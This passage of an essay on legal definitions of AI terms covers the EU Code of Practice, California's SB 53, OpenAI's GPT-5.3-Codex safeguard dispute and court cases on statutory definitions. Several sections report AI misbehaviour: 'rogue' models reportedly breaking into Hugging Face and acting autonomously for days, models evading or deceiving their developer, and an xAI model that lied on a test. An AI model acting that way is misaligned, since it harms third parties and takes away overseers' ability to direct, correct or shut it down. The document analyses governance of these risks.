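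For each risk, a company following the Code then works out scenarios in which the model could cause the harm, gathers evidence about the model, and estimates how probable and severe the harm would be. It decides whether the risk is acceptable using risk tiers it set in advance. Larkfield's lawyers can therefore replace "systemic risk" in their register with separate entries that an engineer can test.

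The Code's entry for loss of control concerns people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Unlike SB 53's loss-of-control clause, it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, so a company could have to assess a serious loss-of-control risk under the Code but have nothing to report under the Californian clause. This is partly because the Code deals with risks in advance, while the clause deals with events that have happened.

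The Code lists misalignment with human intent as a possible source of this risk, and treats misalignment with human values separately. A model that helps someone commit fraud is aligned with that person's intent but not with human values. The Code doesn't specify whose intent matters when the developer, the customer and the user want different things. Providers must consider misalignment when they assess a model, but they can choose how to measure it and don't have to prove that the model is aligned.

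*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* reserves the presumption of conformity with the Act for harmonised standards, while *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) extends it to compliance with the Code. The first reading is better because Article 40 attaches the presumption to published standards, whereas Article 55(2) lets a provider "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance. Under the Code's objectives, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, following the Code is also not conclusive evidence of compliance.

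A provider that signs is therefore using the Code to show the Commission that it complies with the Act, though the Commission may still find that proof insufficient. If the provider breaks the Code, it can no longer rely on it as proof, but it has not necessarily broken the Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* also reports that the Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, on the ground that codes "have limited legal effect". The Commission still takes commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, and a company that has promised to do something will find it awkward to argue that the Act never required it.

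Lawyers have begun to interpret the Code as they would a statute. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, is a report on Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company manages systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires providers to define and allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Two further measures cover resources and a healthy "risk culture".

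The report interprets these measures by their wording, context and purpose, as the Court of Justice would interpret a statute. It also applies general principles of EU law, including proportionality and *effet utile* (a provision should have a practical effect). It combines this interpretation with practices from other safety-critical industries to make recommendations, including a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

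The method of interpretation can change what a company has to do. Suppose Larkfield gave risk ownership and risk assurance to the same manager. Measure 8.1 sets out four responsibilities, and on a very literal reading one person could hold two of them. A reading based on purpose would probably require two people, because assurance means checking that the company is managing the risk properly, and a manager who checks her own work provides little assurance.

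Applying these methods to a voluntary text is somewhat odd. Outside experts drafted the Code after consulting hundreds of participants who wanted different things, so interpreters can't infer its purpose from a legislature's aims. Still, a signatory needs a way to determine what "appropriate" resources means, and reading the Code in light of the Act is better than letting each company decide for itself.

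### Company frameworks under SB 53

California law binds large AI developers to rules they write themselves. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law defines "catastrophic risk", but each company decides when a model is capable enough to pose one.

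Under *California § 22757.15* (Counsel Stack, 2025), a developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces the same penalties as one that fails to report an incident, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. A company's stipulated definition therefore gains legal effect, but only for that company. If two developers define "high cyber capability" differently, the same model could put one in breach but not the other.

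The company can also change its definitions without approval. It must publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. The statute sets no standard for the justification. A later change presumably can't excuse an earlier breach, but a company that expects to breach its framework can amend it first.

A developer's framework can also bring outside standards into the law. Developers must describe how they approach incorporating national and international standards, but this doesn't require them to adopt any. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach as "informed by" standards including NIST's framework and ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. The Attorney General could check whether a developer had kept a promise to meet every requirement of ISO 42001, but it is hard to see what would violate a promise to be informed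 by it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute over a company's own wording began about a month after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. A few days later the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards required by its own safety framework and so might have violated the law. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

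The argument concerned a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for several kinds of dangerous capability. A model has High cybersecurity capability if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The table's safeguards column requires protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of such a model, with no further condition. These protections are meant for a model that works against its own developer.

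The neighbouring column describes the risk that a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, damage the company's ability to track and mitigate every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI argued that the "in conjunction with" wording also limited the safeguards, making them compulsory only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy.

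In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI called its existing wording "ambiguous" and said this was what it meant. It acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact and would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal deployment risks. Without the disputed condition, then, OpenAI would have had difficulty showing that it met the requirement.

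The wording favours the Midas Project's reading. The condition is missing from the column headed as safeguards, where a reader would look for what OpenAI must do. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for a model that combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any tracked area. The cybersecurity entry would add little if it applied only to the same combination.

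OpenAI's best argument is based on the purpose of the protections. The risk column gives only one reason to worry about misalignment in a model that is good at hacking, and that reason involves long-range autonomy. If a model can't sustain a plan, protections against it pursuing its own plans may seem unnecessary. The drafters plausibly had this in mind, but the text they published is harder to read that way.

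Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The company had no robust test for it and relied on proxies and internal experts, who concluded that the model lacked it. For cybersecurity, by contrast, the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but applied the label as a precaution because it couldn't rule this out. Applying the same precaution to autonomy would have triggered the safeguards. The system card reports that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", though this doesn't establish that it passed any threshold.

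SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. Under California contract law, if other methods of interpretation fail, courts read uncertain wording against the party that caused the uncertainty, which here would be OpenAI. But a framework isn't a contract, and courts are often reluctant to impose penalties under unclear rules. The statute excuses false statements about compliance if they were reasonable and made in good faith, but this exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misread its own framework could still be liable for failing to follow it.

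The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. There is also some doubt about whether the disputed table had legal force. The Midas Project treats the Preparedness Framework as the one that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow, but on 28 May OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework under SB 53. It is unclear which document had that status in February. If the Preparedness Framework did not, OpenAI may have broken a promise without violating its legal duty to follow its SB 53 framework.

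Precise numbers don't necessarily prevent such disputes. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, describes a rule that xAI adopted in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The rule barred the release of a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later xAI released a programming model that scored 71.9 per cent. The company argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding, so the dispute became about which models the rule covered.

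### Separate frameworks for the law

OpenAI's two frameworks use similar definitions for different purposes. The legal one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has three tiers of cyber capability. The upper two repeat much of the wording of the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds but omit the safeguards listed alongside them. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate protections. Under the legal framework, it undertakes to apply "appropriate" mitigations and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The Attorney General would find it much harder to prove a breach of that undertaking than of a requirement to halt development.

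The frameworks also differ on how much harm counts as "severe". In the Preparedness Framework it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The legal framework includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, roughly SB 53's figures. Anyone at OpenAI who writes about "severe harm" therefore has to know which framework applies. The legal framework uses "systemic" risk for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. Its definition of loss of control draws on both the Code, which covers directing and shutting down a model, and SB 53, which lists crimes a model might commit.

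The gap between the two frameworks mattered after the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that several experts thought the models had reached the Critical level. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading of the definition, but noted that part of it requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". It wasn't clear that the models had done so. However, a model can also meet the definition solely by developing new attack strategies against well-defended targets from a high-level goal.

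Johnston also returned to the February dispute, arguing that OpenAI could no longer omit the misalignment safeguards on the grounds that its models lacked long-range autonomy, because the July models had reportedly acted on their own for days. By then, though, OpenAI had a different document as its framework under California law, and Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

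Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the statute and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Anthropic says the voluntary policy reflects what it considers best practice, even where this goes beyond or differs from legal requirements. Gallagher objects that the compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding mitigations to them, while the more detailed promises are in the voluntary policy, which nobody can enforce.

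A reasonable argument for keeping the two documents apart is that companies would make fewer ambitious promises if each one could lead to a fine, and the public would learn less about what they consider safe. But the separation also means that the law enforces the vaguer document. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. SB 53 didn't prevent this because the commitment was in the voluntary policy. Even if the commitment had been in the legal framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the change and a justification within 30 days.

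Gallagher would prefer that someone other than the companies write the standards. In the United States, a private board of experts, supervised by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules that companies must follow. A similar board for AI could define capability thresholds and the matching safeguards, and companies could not loosen them before a release. Gallagher also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53's lack of prescribed content may be a strength because the technology is changing too fast for officials to define the best standards. That is a good objection to putting detailed thresholds in a statute, but a weaker one to an expert board that can revise them every year. The board would still need enough access to the companies' models to know what to write.

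## Can ordinary meaning override a legal definition?

Judges, like other readers, already know the everyday sense of a term that a law defines. Most people would probably call the break-in at Hugging Face a critical safety incident, but under SB 53 it counts as one only if the models deceived OpenAI in a particular way. A lawyer who wanted the law to cover it anyway might argue that judges should give the phrase its ordinary meaning. American courts normally reject such arguments, but in a 2014 case about poison on a door knob, the Supreme Court let ordinary meaning narrow a very broad definition.

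### The definition normally controls

In *Stenberg v. Carhart* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Nebraska law against "partial birth abortion". The term ordinarily referred to one procedure, and the state's attorney general argued that the law banned only that one. But legislators had defined the term to include delivering "a substantial portion" of a living fetus before the step that kills it, which also described the most common method of abortion in the second trimester before viability. The Court held that the definition applied even where it departed from ordinary meaning: "When a statute includes an explicit definition, we must follow that definition". It therefore rejected the attorney general's narrower reading and struck down the law. In 2022 the Court overturned the abortion precedents behind the decision, but not its rule about definitions.

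The US Supreme Court followed a statutory definition over a word's ordinary meaning in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers said his company had fired him after he told senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law. In everyday English, that makes him a whistleblower. But the statute he sued under defined a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, and Somers hadn't done so. All nine justices agreed that the statute's ban on retaliation did not protect him.

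State courts can be just as literal. Stanford Law School's *California Ruling That Bees Are Fish Is Sea Change for Environmental Law* (2022), an article by a lawyer who argued the case, reports that a California appeal court held that bees are fish under the state's endangered species law. The definition of "fish" includes invertebrates, and the court declined to limit it to aquatic ones.

### A poisoned door knob

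In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer and bought another toxic chemical, potassium dichromate, on Amazon. Over the following months she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on her car door, mailbox and door knob. Both can kill in high enough doses, but Bond hoped to give Haynes a rash. Haynes could see the chemicals and avoided them except once, when she burned her thumb and rinsed it with water.

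The local police took no action, but postal inspectors set up cameras and caught Bond stealing an envelope and putting potassium dichromate in the muffler of Haynes's car. Federal prosecutors charged her with mail theft and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but reserved her right to appeal, and the trial court sentenced her to six years in prison.

The weapons charge came from a 1998 statute implementing an international treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention. The statute defines "chemical weapon" to cover any toxic chemical, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity suit that purpose. A "toxic chemical" is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its action on life processes. Permitted purposes include peaceful ones related to activities such as farming, research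 and medicine. Bond's chemicals could kill, and revenge is not a peaceful purpose, so on a plain reading she had used a chemical weapon.

All nine justices thought Bond's conviction on the chemical weapons charge should not stand, but they disagreed about why. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them in *Bond v. United States* (2014), concluded that the statute did not cover what she did. He argued that no educated speaker of English would say she had used a chemical weapon, because "weapon" typically suggests combat and nobody calls smearing irritants on a mailbox combat. On the government's reading, he wrote, a parent whose children wouldn't clean the fish tank would be guilty of a serious federal crime for considering poisoning the goldfish with a few drops of vinegar.

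Roberts also argued from federalism, the division of power between the national government and the states. States usually prosecute local crimes, and the Court presumes that Congress doesn't mean to take over that work unless it makes this clear. Pennsylvania already had laws against assault, reckless endangerment and harassment. The government's reading would have made almost every poisoning in the country a federal offence, and Roberts did not accept that a broadly worded definition showed clearly enough that Congress wanted that.

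Courts generally use a presumption like this to choose between readings of an unclear text, so Roberts had to identify an ambiguity. He cited the definition's "improbably broad reach" given the term it defined, the serious consequences of reading it literally, and the treaty's concern with war and terrorism. *Bond v. United States*, a post on Marquette University Law School's faculty blog, attributes the ambiguity largely to the gap between the ordinary meaning and the statutory one.

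In a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States*, Justice Antonin Scalia called Congress's definition of a toxic chemical "utterly clear" and cited the rule from *Stenberg*. He accepted that a defined term can help readers understand an ambiguous definition. For example, if the definition of "breeze" contains the word "draft", readers know that "draft" doesn't mean beer or military conscription. But he thought this definition needed no such help, and that there would be little point in writing a clear definition if ordinary meaning could override it.

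Scalia also complained that nobody could now tell what the statute prohibited, because under Roberts's reading the answer depends on both the chemical and how someone uses it. Detergent under the sink is apparently not a chemical weapon, but it is unclear whether it becomes one if someone puts it in a neighbourhood water fountain. Nor do the circumstances of use help when someone is charged with possessing or stockpiling a chemical. Scalia would have applied the definition as written and then held that the Constitution did not allow Congress to punish Bond under it.

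Scalia has the better argument about the words. It is hard to find a phrase in the definition with two meanings, and Roberts seems to infer the ambiguity from results he finds implausible. But Roberts probably came closer to what Congress wanted. Federal prosecutors had brought only a handful of cases under the statute, mostly against people with terrorist plots or extremely dangerous substances. Both justices also accepted that some presumptions apply even to clear text, such as the presumption that federal laws don't apply abroad. Scalia replied that Congress knows about those presumptions and can write laws accordingly, but nobody in 1998 could have known about the one Roberts applied.

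### How far Bond goes

*Bond* does not establish that ordinary meaning overrides a legal definition. Roberts described the case as unusual and the Court's analysis as "appropriately limited", and he relied on the ordinary meaning, the treaty and federalism together. It is hard to know whether he would have reached the same result without the federalism argument. *Why Can't Consequences Create Ambiguity?* (2014), a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, warned that with this argument the majority might have planted a "time bomb": a general rule that Congress must speak plainly whenever it regulates something the states have traditionally regulated.

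*Bond* would be of limited use in a dispute about an AI definition because its federalism presumption concerns how courts read federal statutes. The presumption wouldn't help a developer who wanted a narrow reading of SB 53, which is a state law. It doesn't apply in EU law either, where the Court of Justice considers a law's wording, context and purpose.

The U.S. Supreme Court has since used *Bond* for a more modest point, in *Delligatti v. United States* (2025). Delligatti had recruited gang members to kill a suspected informant and given them a loaded revolver. Using a gun during a "crime of violence" carries an additional sentence, and Congress defined that phrase as a felony that has "the use, attempted use, or threatened use of physical force" as an element. Courts must ask whether the offence always involves force, whatever the defendant did. In New York a parent can commit murder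 by deliberately withholding food from a child, so Delligatti argued that murder doesn't always involve force. Ten federal appeals courts had divided over whether a failure to act can be a crime of violence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Clarifies That a “Crime of Violence” May Be Committed by “Omission”*.

The justices ruled against him seven to two. Justice Clarence Thomas, who had joined Scalia's opinion in *Bond*, delivered the majority opinion and cited *Bond*. He wrote that the ordinary meaning of a defined term is an important clue when a court chooses among interpretations of the definition. Murder is the most typical crime of violence, so a reading that excluded it was probably wrong. Scalia had allowed ordinary meaning much the same role in 2014, but this time it favoured a broader reading instead of a narrower one.

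Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, started with the words of the definition instead of the term it defined. He imagined a lifeguard who sits in his chair and watches an enemy drown. The lifeguard may be guilty of a serious crime, but Gorsuch did not think he had used physical force against anyone. Both sides therefore relied on ordinary meaning, but the majority's reading rested on the term "crime of violence" and Gorsuch's on the phrase "use of physical force."

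Garner (2018), in *Can a Town Be a Museum?*, says a court can give a defined term only the meaning in its definition or assume that the term also keeps its ordinary meaning. He generally prefers the second approach because he doesn't entirely trust lawyers to define words well. His preference makes sense when a definition seems broad by accident, but it is harder to justify when legislators chose the limits on purpose, as California's seem to have done when they required death or injury in some clauses of SB 53 and not in others.

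### Are readers pulled toward the everyday sense?

The justices in *Bond* disagreed about how much weight to give to what an ordinary speaker would say, but their only evidence of it was dictionaries and examples. In *Delligatti*, Gorsuch cited a lower-court judge's search of a large database of American English. The judge found 47 non-specialist instances of "use of physical force", all referring to physical contact. This is evidence of how people use the phrase in ordinary writing, but it doesn't show how they would read a statute that defined it.

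Some experiments bear on this indirectly. Lewis's *Competing Conceptual Inferences and the Limits of Experimental Jurisprudence* describes experiments by Roseanna Sommers, which found that ordinary people tend to think a person can validly consent even when someone has deceived them. Lawyers generally treat such consent as invalid. Other researchers asked whether a man who joins a research study, and then has an accident that changes his moral character, should be allowed to have his data destroyed. Ordinary people tended to say no if he had become a worse person, whereas lawyers were more likely to protect his right to withdraw.

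These results suggest that non-lawyers who meet a familiar word in a statute may start from a different meaning than lawyers do. To test whether a written definition corrects this, researchers could give two groups the same definition, attached to "chemical weapon" for one group and to an invented term such as "Class 4 substance" for the other, and ask both whether it covers Bond's powder. If the everyday meaning influences readers, fewer people in the "chemical weapon" group should say yes. The experiment would be easy to repeat with "systemic risk" or "frontier model", preferably with engineers and lawyers as well as the general public. In their plain-language advice, American officials warn that readers forget special meanings within a few pages. This gives reason to expect such an effect, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is or whether legal training removes it.

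### Why a definition passes uncertainty on

Even readers who follow a definition perfectly may disagree about what it covers, because the words in the definition also need interpreting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" to describe how general words have both clear cases and doubtful ones that nobody settled in advance. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but a bicycle or a toy car might not be. Suppose the town council defines "vehicle" as "a wheeled machine that carries people". The toy car is now allowed and the bicycle is not. The definition has probably reduced the uncertainty, but visitors can still argue about skateboards and wheelchairs, because "machine" and "carries" have doubtful cases too.

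Nebraska's attorney general argued that "substantial portion" meant the whole body up to the head, although the bill's sponsor had agreed during debate that a foot would be enough. In England and Wales, Parliament broke mental capacity down into several abilities, such as the ability to understand relevant information and to "use or weigh" it. Lewis describes a study of 131 court cases from 2008 to 2018, in which Scott Kim and colleagues found that judges and expert witnesses gave "understand" eight different meanings, from remembering information to caring about it. Seven of these overlapped with meanings they gave to "use or weigh". Parliament presumably listed the abilities to make capacity easier to assess, but courts had trouble distinguishing them.

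A definition can be strange without being especially uncertain. Hardly anyone would guess that a legal definition of "fish" covers bees because it includes invertebrates. But "invertebrate" has a fairly settled meaning, so a biologist who knows the definition can apply it to thousands of species without a court ruling. A definition that sounds natural but uses vague words may surprise fewer people and still lead to more disputes.

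A numerical threshold removes one source of doubt, because a quantity is either above it or not. But the law still has to describe in words what to count, and those words have open texture too. The number still helps, because disputes about those words matter only to people near the threshold.

### "Loss of control" and a FLOP threshold

None of these cases concerned AI, so applying them to AI definitions is a matter of analysis, and a judge might see things differently.

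SB 53 leaves "loss of control" to its ordinary meaning, which is unclear in many cases. Suppose a hospital schedules medication with an agent built on Larkfield's newest model, which is large enough for the law to apply. A nurse tells the agent to stop, but a software fault keeps it running for ten minutes, and a patient gets a harmful double dose. The nurse had no control over the agent, but Larkfield could have cut off its access at any moment. Or suppose thieves copy the model and use it to injure someone. Larkfield has lost control of that copy, but the thieves control it.

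A longer definition would help only up to a point. The EU's Code of Practice refers to losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which makes it clearer that a model can be out of control without any intention to escape. But someone still has to decide what rate of failed instructions makes a model unreliable, presumably somewhere between one in a million and half.

If a judge found two readings of "loss of control" equally plausible, *Delligatti* suggests asking which better fits the ordinary meaning of "critical safety incident". A model that evades its developer and injures someone is a typical case. The ten-minute fault is less typical, although the hospital might reasonably consider any harmful overdose critical. This method couldn't extend the clause to the Hugging Face break-in, because the clause's requirement of death or injury has only one reading.

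California's threshold for a frontier model is less open to dispute. Suppose Larkfield uses 9.4 × 10^25 operations in the original training run of another model and 3 × 10^24 in fine-tuning. It also uses 5 × 10^24 to run an older model that writes the training data.

| What Larkfield counts | Total operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Original training and fine-tuning | 9.7 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus generating the data | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes |

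The statute includes computation used for fine-tuning in the total but doesn't mention computation used to generate data, so lawyers could argue for either figure. A company with half or twice as much computation would be on the same side of the threshold under either reading. No such margin guarantees that a company can ignore a dispute over the meaning of "loss of control".

A precise number also makes it harder for a court to correct a definition that fits poorly. By 2028, a model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations might be so ordinary that no researcher would call it a frontier model. Its developer could cite *Bond* and argue that the definition doesn't match the term, but the argument would be weak because the number isn't ambiguous, and requiring the developer of a mediocre model to report serious accidents is much less odd than prosecuting a parent over a goldfish. The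 EU's rebuttable presumption avoids this problem but brings back the uncertainty about what counts as high-impact capabilities.

A court would find it even harder to correct the opposite problem, where a model just under California's threshold matches the world's best. The majority in *Delligatti* adopted a broad reading only because it thought the words allowed one, and nobody can read "more than 10^26" to include a smaller number. The Legislature would have to amend SB 53 to cover such a model.

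## Does legal authority solve the implementation problem?

If California's Legislature lowered the threshold in SB 53, the legal meaning of "frontier model" would change when the amendment took effect. Nobody can change the phrase's meaning in conference talks that way, and several philosophers doubt that anyone can deliberately change a shared meaning. Legal definitions are a good test of this doubt because a legislature has powers that a philosopher with a better definition lacks. Those powers guarantee legal effect and can produce considerable compliance use, but they do much less to increase uptake, and there are reasons to welcome that limit.

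### Why meanings are hard to change on purpose

Conceptual engineers assess words, propose better meanings and try to get people to use them. Herman Cappelen, in *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, argues that we largely lack control over the last step, for three reasons. A word's meaning depends partly on how speakers first introduced it and passed it on, and nobody can change that history or recover much of it. It also depends on how people use the word across billions of utterances, and each speaker produces very few of them. Even someone who knew all these facts wouldn't know how they combine to fix a meaning. Cappelen thinks English would collapse if it were easy to change, because its speakers want too many incompatible things from it.

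Cappelen (2018), in *Conceptual Engineering*, still thinks people can reasonably try to change concepts. He compares it to talking about crime in Baltimore, which hardly affects what happens there but isn't pointless. Local efforts may do better, though he reports that even the speed bumps on his own street were more or less beyond his control.

Cappelen's three reasons don't apply well to "systemic risk" as the AI Act defines it. Anyone can look up when legislators introduced that meaning and in what words. Billions of conversations about risk don't change the text of Article 3(65), although they may influence how a judge reads it. As with ordinary words, nobody has a formula for deriving the term's exact meaning, but the Court of Justice can settle it. All three reasons still apply to "systemic risk" outside the Act.

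Max Deutsch (2020), in *Speaker's reference, stipulation, and a dilemma for conceptual engineers*, begins by distinguishing what a word means in a language from what a speaker means by it. If a speaker announces that for the next minute he will use "dog" to mean cats, his listeners will take "dogs purr" as a remark about cats. But "dog" still means dogs in English during that minute, and it would even if loyal followers copied him.

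Nobody knows how conceptual engineers could change the shared meaning of a word. Shared meanings do change, as when "meat" narrowed from food in general to flesh, but we don't know how many speakers must adopt a new meaning, or for how long, before the change is real. Conceptual engineers can immediately stipulate what they themselves will mean by a word, but that achieves very little.

Deutsch accepts that people can easily give a meaning to a new term, such as "gross domestic product", or add a technical sense to an old one. For voter registration, "adult" can mean anyone aged 18 or over, while a particular 17-year-old remains a borderline adult in other conversations. Most legal definitions of AI terms similarly add a technical sense to an existing term.

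By Deutsch's standards, then, legislators have done only the easy task, stipulating a meaning, and not the hard one. That seems right, but an easy stipulation can still matter a great deal. The stipulated meaning of "adult", for example, determines who may vote. Deutsch objects that adding such meanings is not a new philosophical method, which leaves open how much effect they can have when officials act on them.

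Céline Henne finds two separate problems in this debate. The first is how people's uses of a word turn into its meaning, which can look mysterious. She thinks this problem disappears for anyone who sees meaning as only an abstraction from use. The second is the practical problem of getting people to use a word differently. A statute can't help with the first problem, but it might well help with the second.

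### Smaller communities and social norms

Matsui objects that philosophers have set the goal either too high, at changing a whole society's language, or too low, at being understood in a single conversation. A lasting change within a subgroup can be enough. Botanists classify tomatoes and cucumbers as fruit for their own work, so it doesn't matter to them that cooks disagree. Other groups want a wider change but still benefit if they don't achieve it. Disabled people and their allies can use "disability" to mean the interaction between an impairment and a person's surroundings. Even if the rest of society keeps the older medical sense, this helps them explain their experiences to each other and argue for accommodations.

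Members of such a group can also use the new sense among themselves and the old one with outsiders. Compliance lawyers might be one such group. If the lawyers at Larkfield, the invented AI developer, and at its competitors came to use "systemic risk" in the Act's sense whenever they discussed work with each other, that would be a local success, even if they didn't use it that way at home.

Larkfield's engineers also switch between senses, but they use the legal one only when a form requires it. Botanists keep their sense of "fruit" without anyone enforcing it, whereas the engineers would presumably forget the legal sense within weeks if the EU repealed the Act.

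The philosopher Christian Nimtz proposes a way to reach larger groups. He draws on Cristina Bicchieri's theory that most people follow a social norm because people whose example matters to them follow it and think others should too. Villagers may take up an inconvenient hygiene routine because their leaders have. A conceptual engineer would first find a group that leans toward the new meaning and that other speakers respect on the subject, and persuade that group by argument. The engineer would then persuade everyone else that the group has good reasons for using the word this way. Most speakers would never need to judge the new meaning for themselves, just as most people leave it to biologists to say what a fish is.

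For AI terms, the respected group might be the people who test models at a few laboratories and government institutes. A statute could help by giving them one wording to discuss. But if they thought Article 3(65) was a poor definition for their work, people who follow their usage would have no reason to copy it just because it is law. Nimtz also concedes that his method won't work for a word like "liberal", because political opponents don't follow the same people. "AI risk" may be becoming such a term, since it is hard to name anyone whom developers, regulators and campaigners would all follow.

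### Queloz and Bieber on institutional control

Cappelen and Deutsch treat our lack of control as a fact about language. Queloz and Bieber argue that it is partly a political choice, because a society can build institutions that make people use a concept. A profession can put one body in charge of its terms, teach them to every trainee, and make admission and promotion depend on using them, as the legal profession does. In medicine, the World Health Organization publishes and regularly revises the International Classification of Diseases so that doctors, insurers, regulators and drug companies can mean the same thing by a diagnosis.

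In principle, a society could extend this control to everything its members think about. Queloz and Bieber imagine a "Ministry of Conceptual Engineering" that chooses people's concepts in every area of life and can enforce its choices. Such a ministry would completely solve the implementation problem, but they give a liberal and a democratic reason not to want it.

The liberal reason draws on the political theorist Judith Shklar, who thought history gives people good grounds to fear concentrated power. A ministry that can improve concepts can also corrupt them. Victor Klemperer, who recorded the language of Nazi Germany, described how twelve years of propaganda had narrowed "heroism" to military daring. Young people who sincerely wanted to unlearn Nazi thinking fell back into it as soon as anyone used the word. Queloz and Bieber argue that the people who benefit from oppressive concepts would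 probably take the ministry over. This is their reply to the objection that a society with such concepts needs a ministry most urgently.

The democratic reason is that a government needs the consent of the governed, and people decide whether to consent partly by judging whether its actions are legitimate. If the government controls what they understand by "legitimate", it can produce the consent that was supposed to limit it. Letting an elected parliament choose the concepts wouldn't remove the danger, because its choices would shape how voters think when they elect the next one.

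Other considerations can outweigh both reasons, and both weaken as the control narrows. Queloz and Bieber therefore accept control within professions that badly need a common vocabulary, provided the controlling body has power only within its domain, openly declares what it is changing, and answers to people who can remove its leaders.

Nimtz replies that this argument shows the danger of only one method, and that persuasion through social norms doesn't require a government ministry. He admits, though, that his own method has a "dark" version, in which a self-appointed group threatens to shame anyone who speaks differently. Groups outside the state can therefore threaten free thought too.

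Legal control of AI vocabulary is far narrower than the ministry's, and it lacks most of what makes professional control work. Lawyers use legal concepts because they trained in them and couldn't practise otherwise. AI researchers don't need a licence, and nobody can ban them from the field for using "systemic risk" in the financial sense. Lawyers can therefore be relied on to use the Act's definitions, but AI researchers, whose work the Act mostly concerns, cannot.

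### How far law gets with two AI terms

"Systemic risk" in the AI Act and "critical safety incident" in SB 53 both have full legal effect. This does not solve the implementation problem, because a definition can have legal effect without anyone using the new meaning.

Compliance does require people to use the legal meaning, and the law gives them a reason to do so. Without the Act, Larkfield's lawyers would have had no reason to keep a register in which "systemic risk" excludes a botched update. The philosophers' proposals rarely include anything that could make legal departments across a whole industry learn a definition within a year or two.

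California's "critical safety incident" is a weaker case, because a company needs the term only when something goes wrong, whereas it uses "systemic risk" continuously to meet its ongoing duties to assess and reduce such risks. The law also keeps incident reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether developers apply the definition carefully every week and find that nothing qualifies, or hardly apply it at all.

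Getting people to adopt the legal meaning is harder still, because they need a reason of their own to prefer it. Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, calls this the authority problem: conceptual engineers have to show people why they should accept a new concept's authority over their thinking. He argues that greater precision isn't generally enough unless people already want precision for its own sake. In other cases, conceptual engineers need to look at what the concept is for.

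Both legal terms do badly on this test outside their statutes. Legislators wrote Article 3(65) to decide which risks certain companies must manage, so its definition requires an impact on the Union market. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can help someone attack a power grid doesn't need that condition. A researcher who collects near misses to learn from them would lose nearly all her cases if she counted only critical safety incidents, because three of the four kinds require actual harm. Both researchers could respect the law and still have good reasons to use the terms differently.

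Being willing to adopt a legal definition may not be enough either. In *Conceptual control*, Fischer (2025) raises the empirical question of how far competent thinkers can reason properly with new senses of words. A safety engineer might adopt the Act's sense of "systemic risk" and still think of a thousand products failing together as an example. If this happens often, even an accepted definition will not guide much of people's thinking.

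### Which features do the work

A legislature has the authority to define terms. It publishes its definitions, can punish people who ignore them, provides courts to interpret them and has a procedure for revising them. These features serve different purposes, and some real cases show what happens when one is missing.

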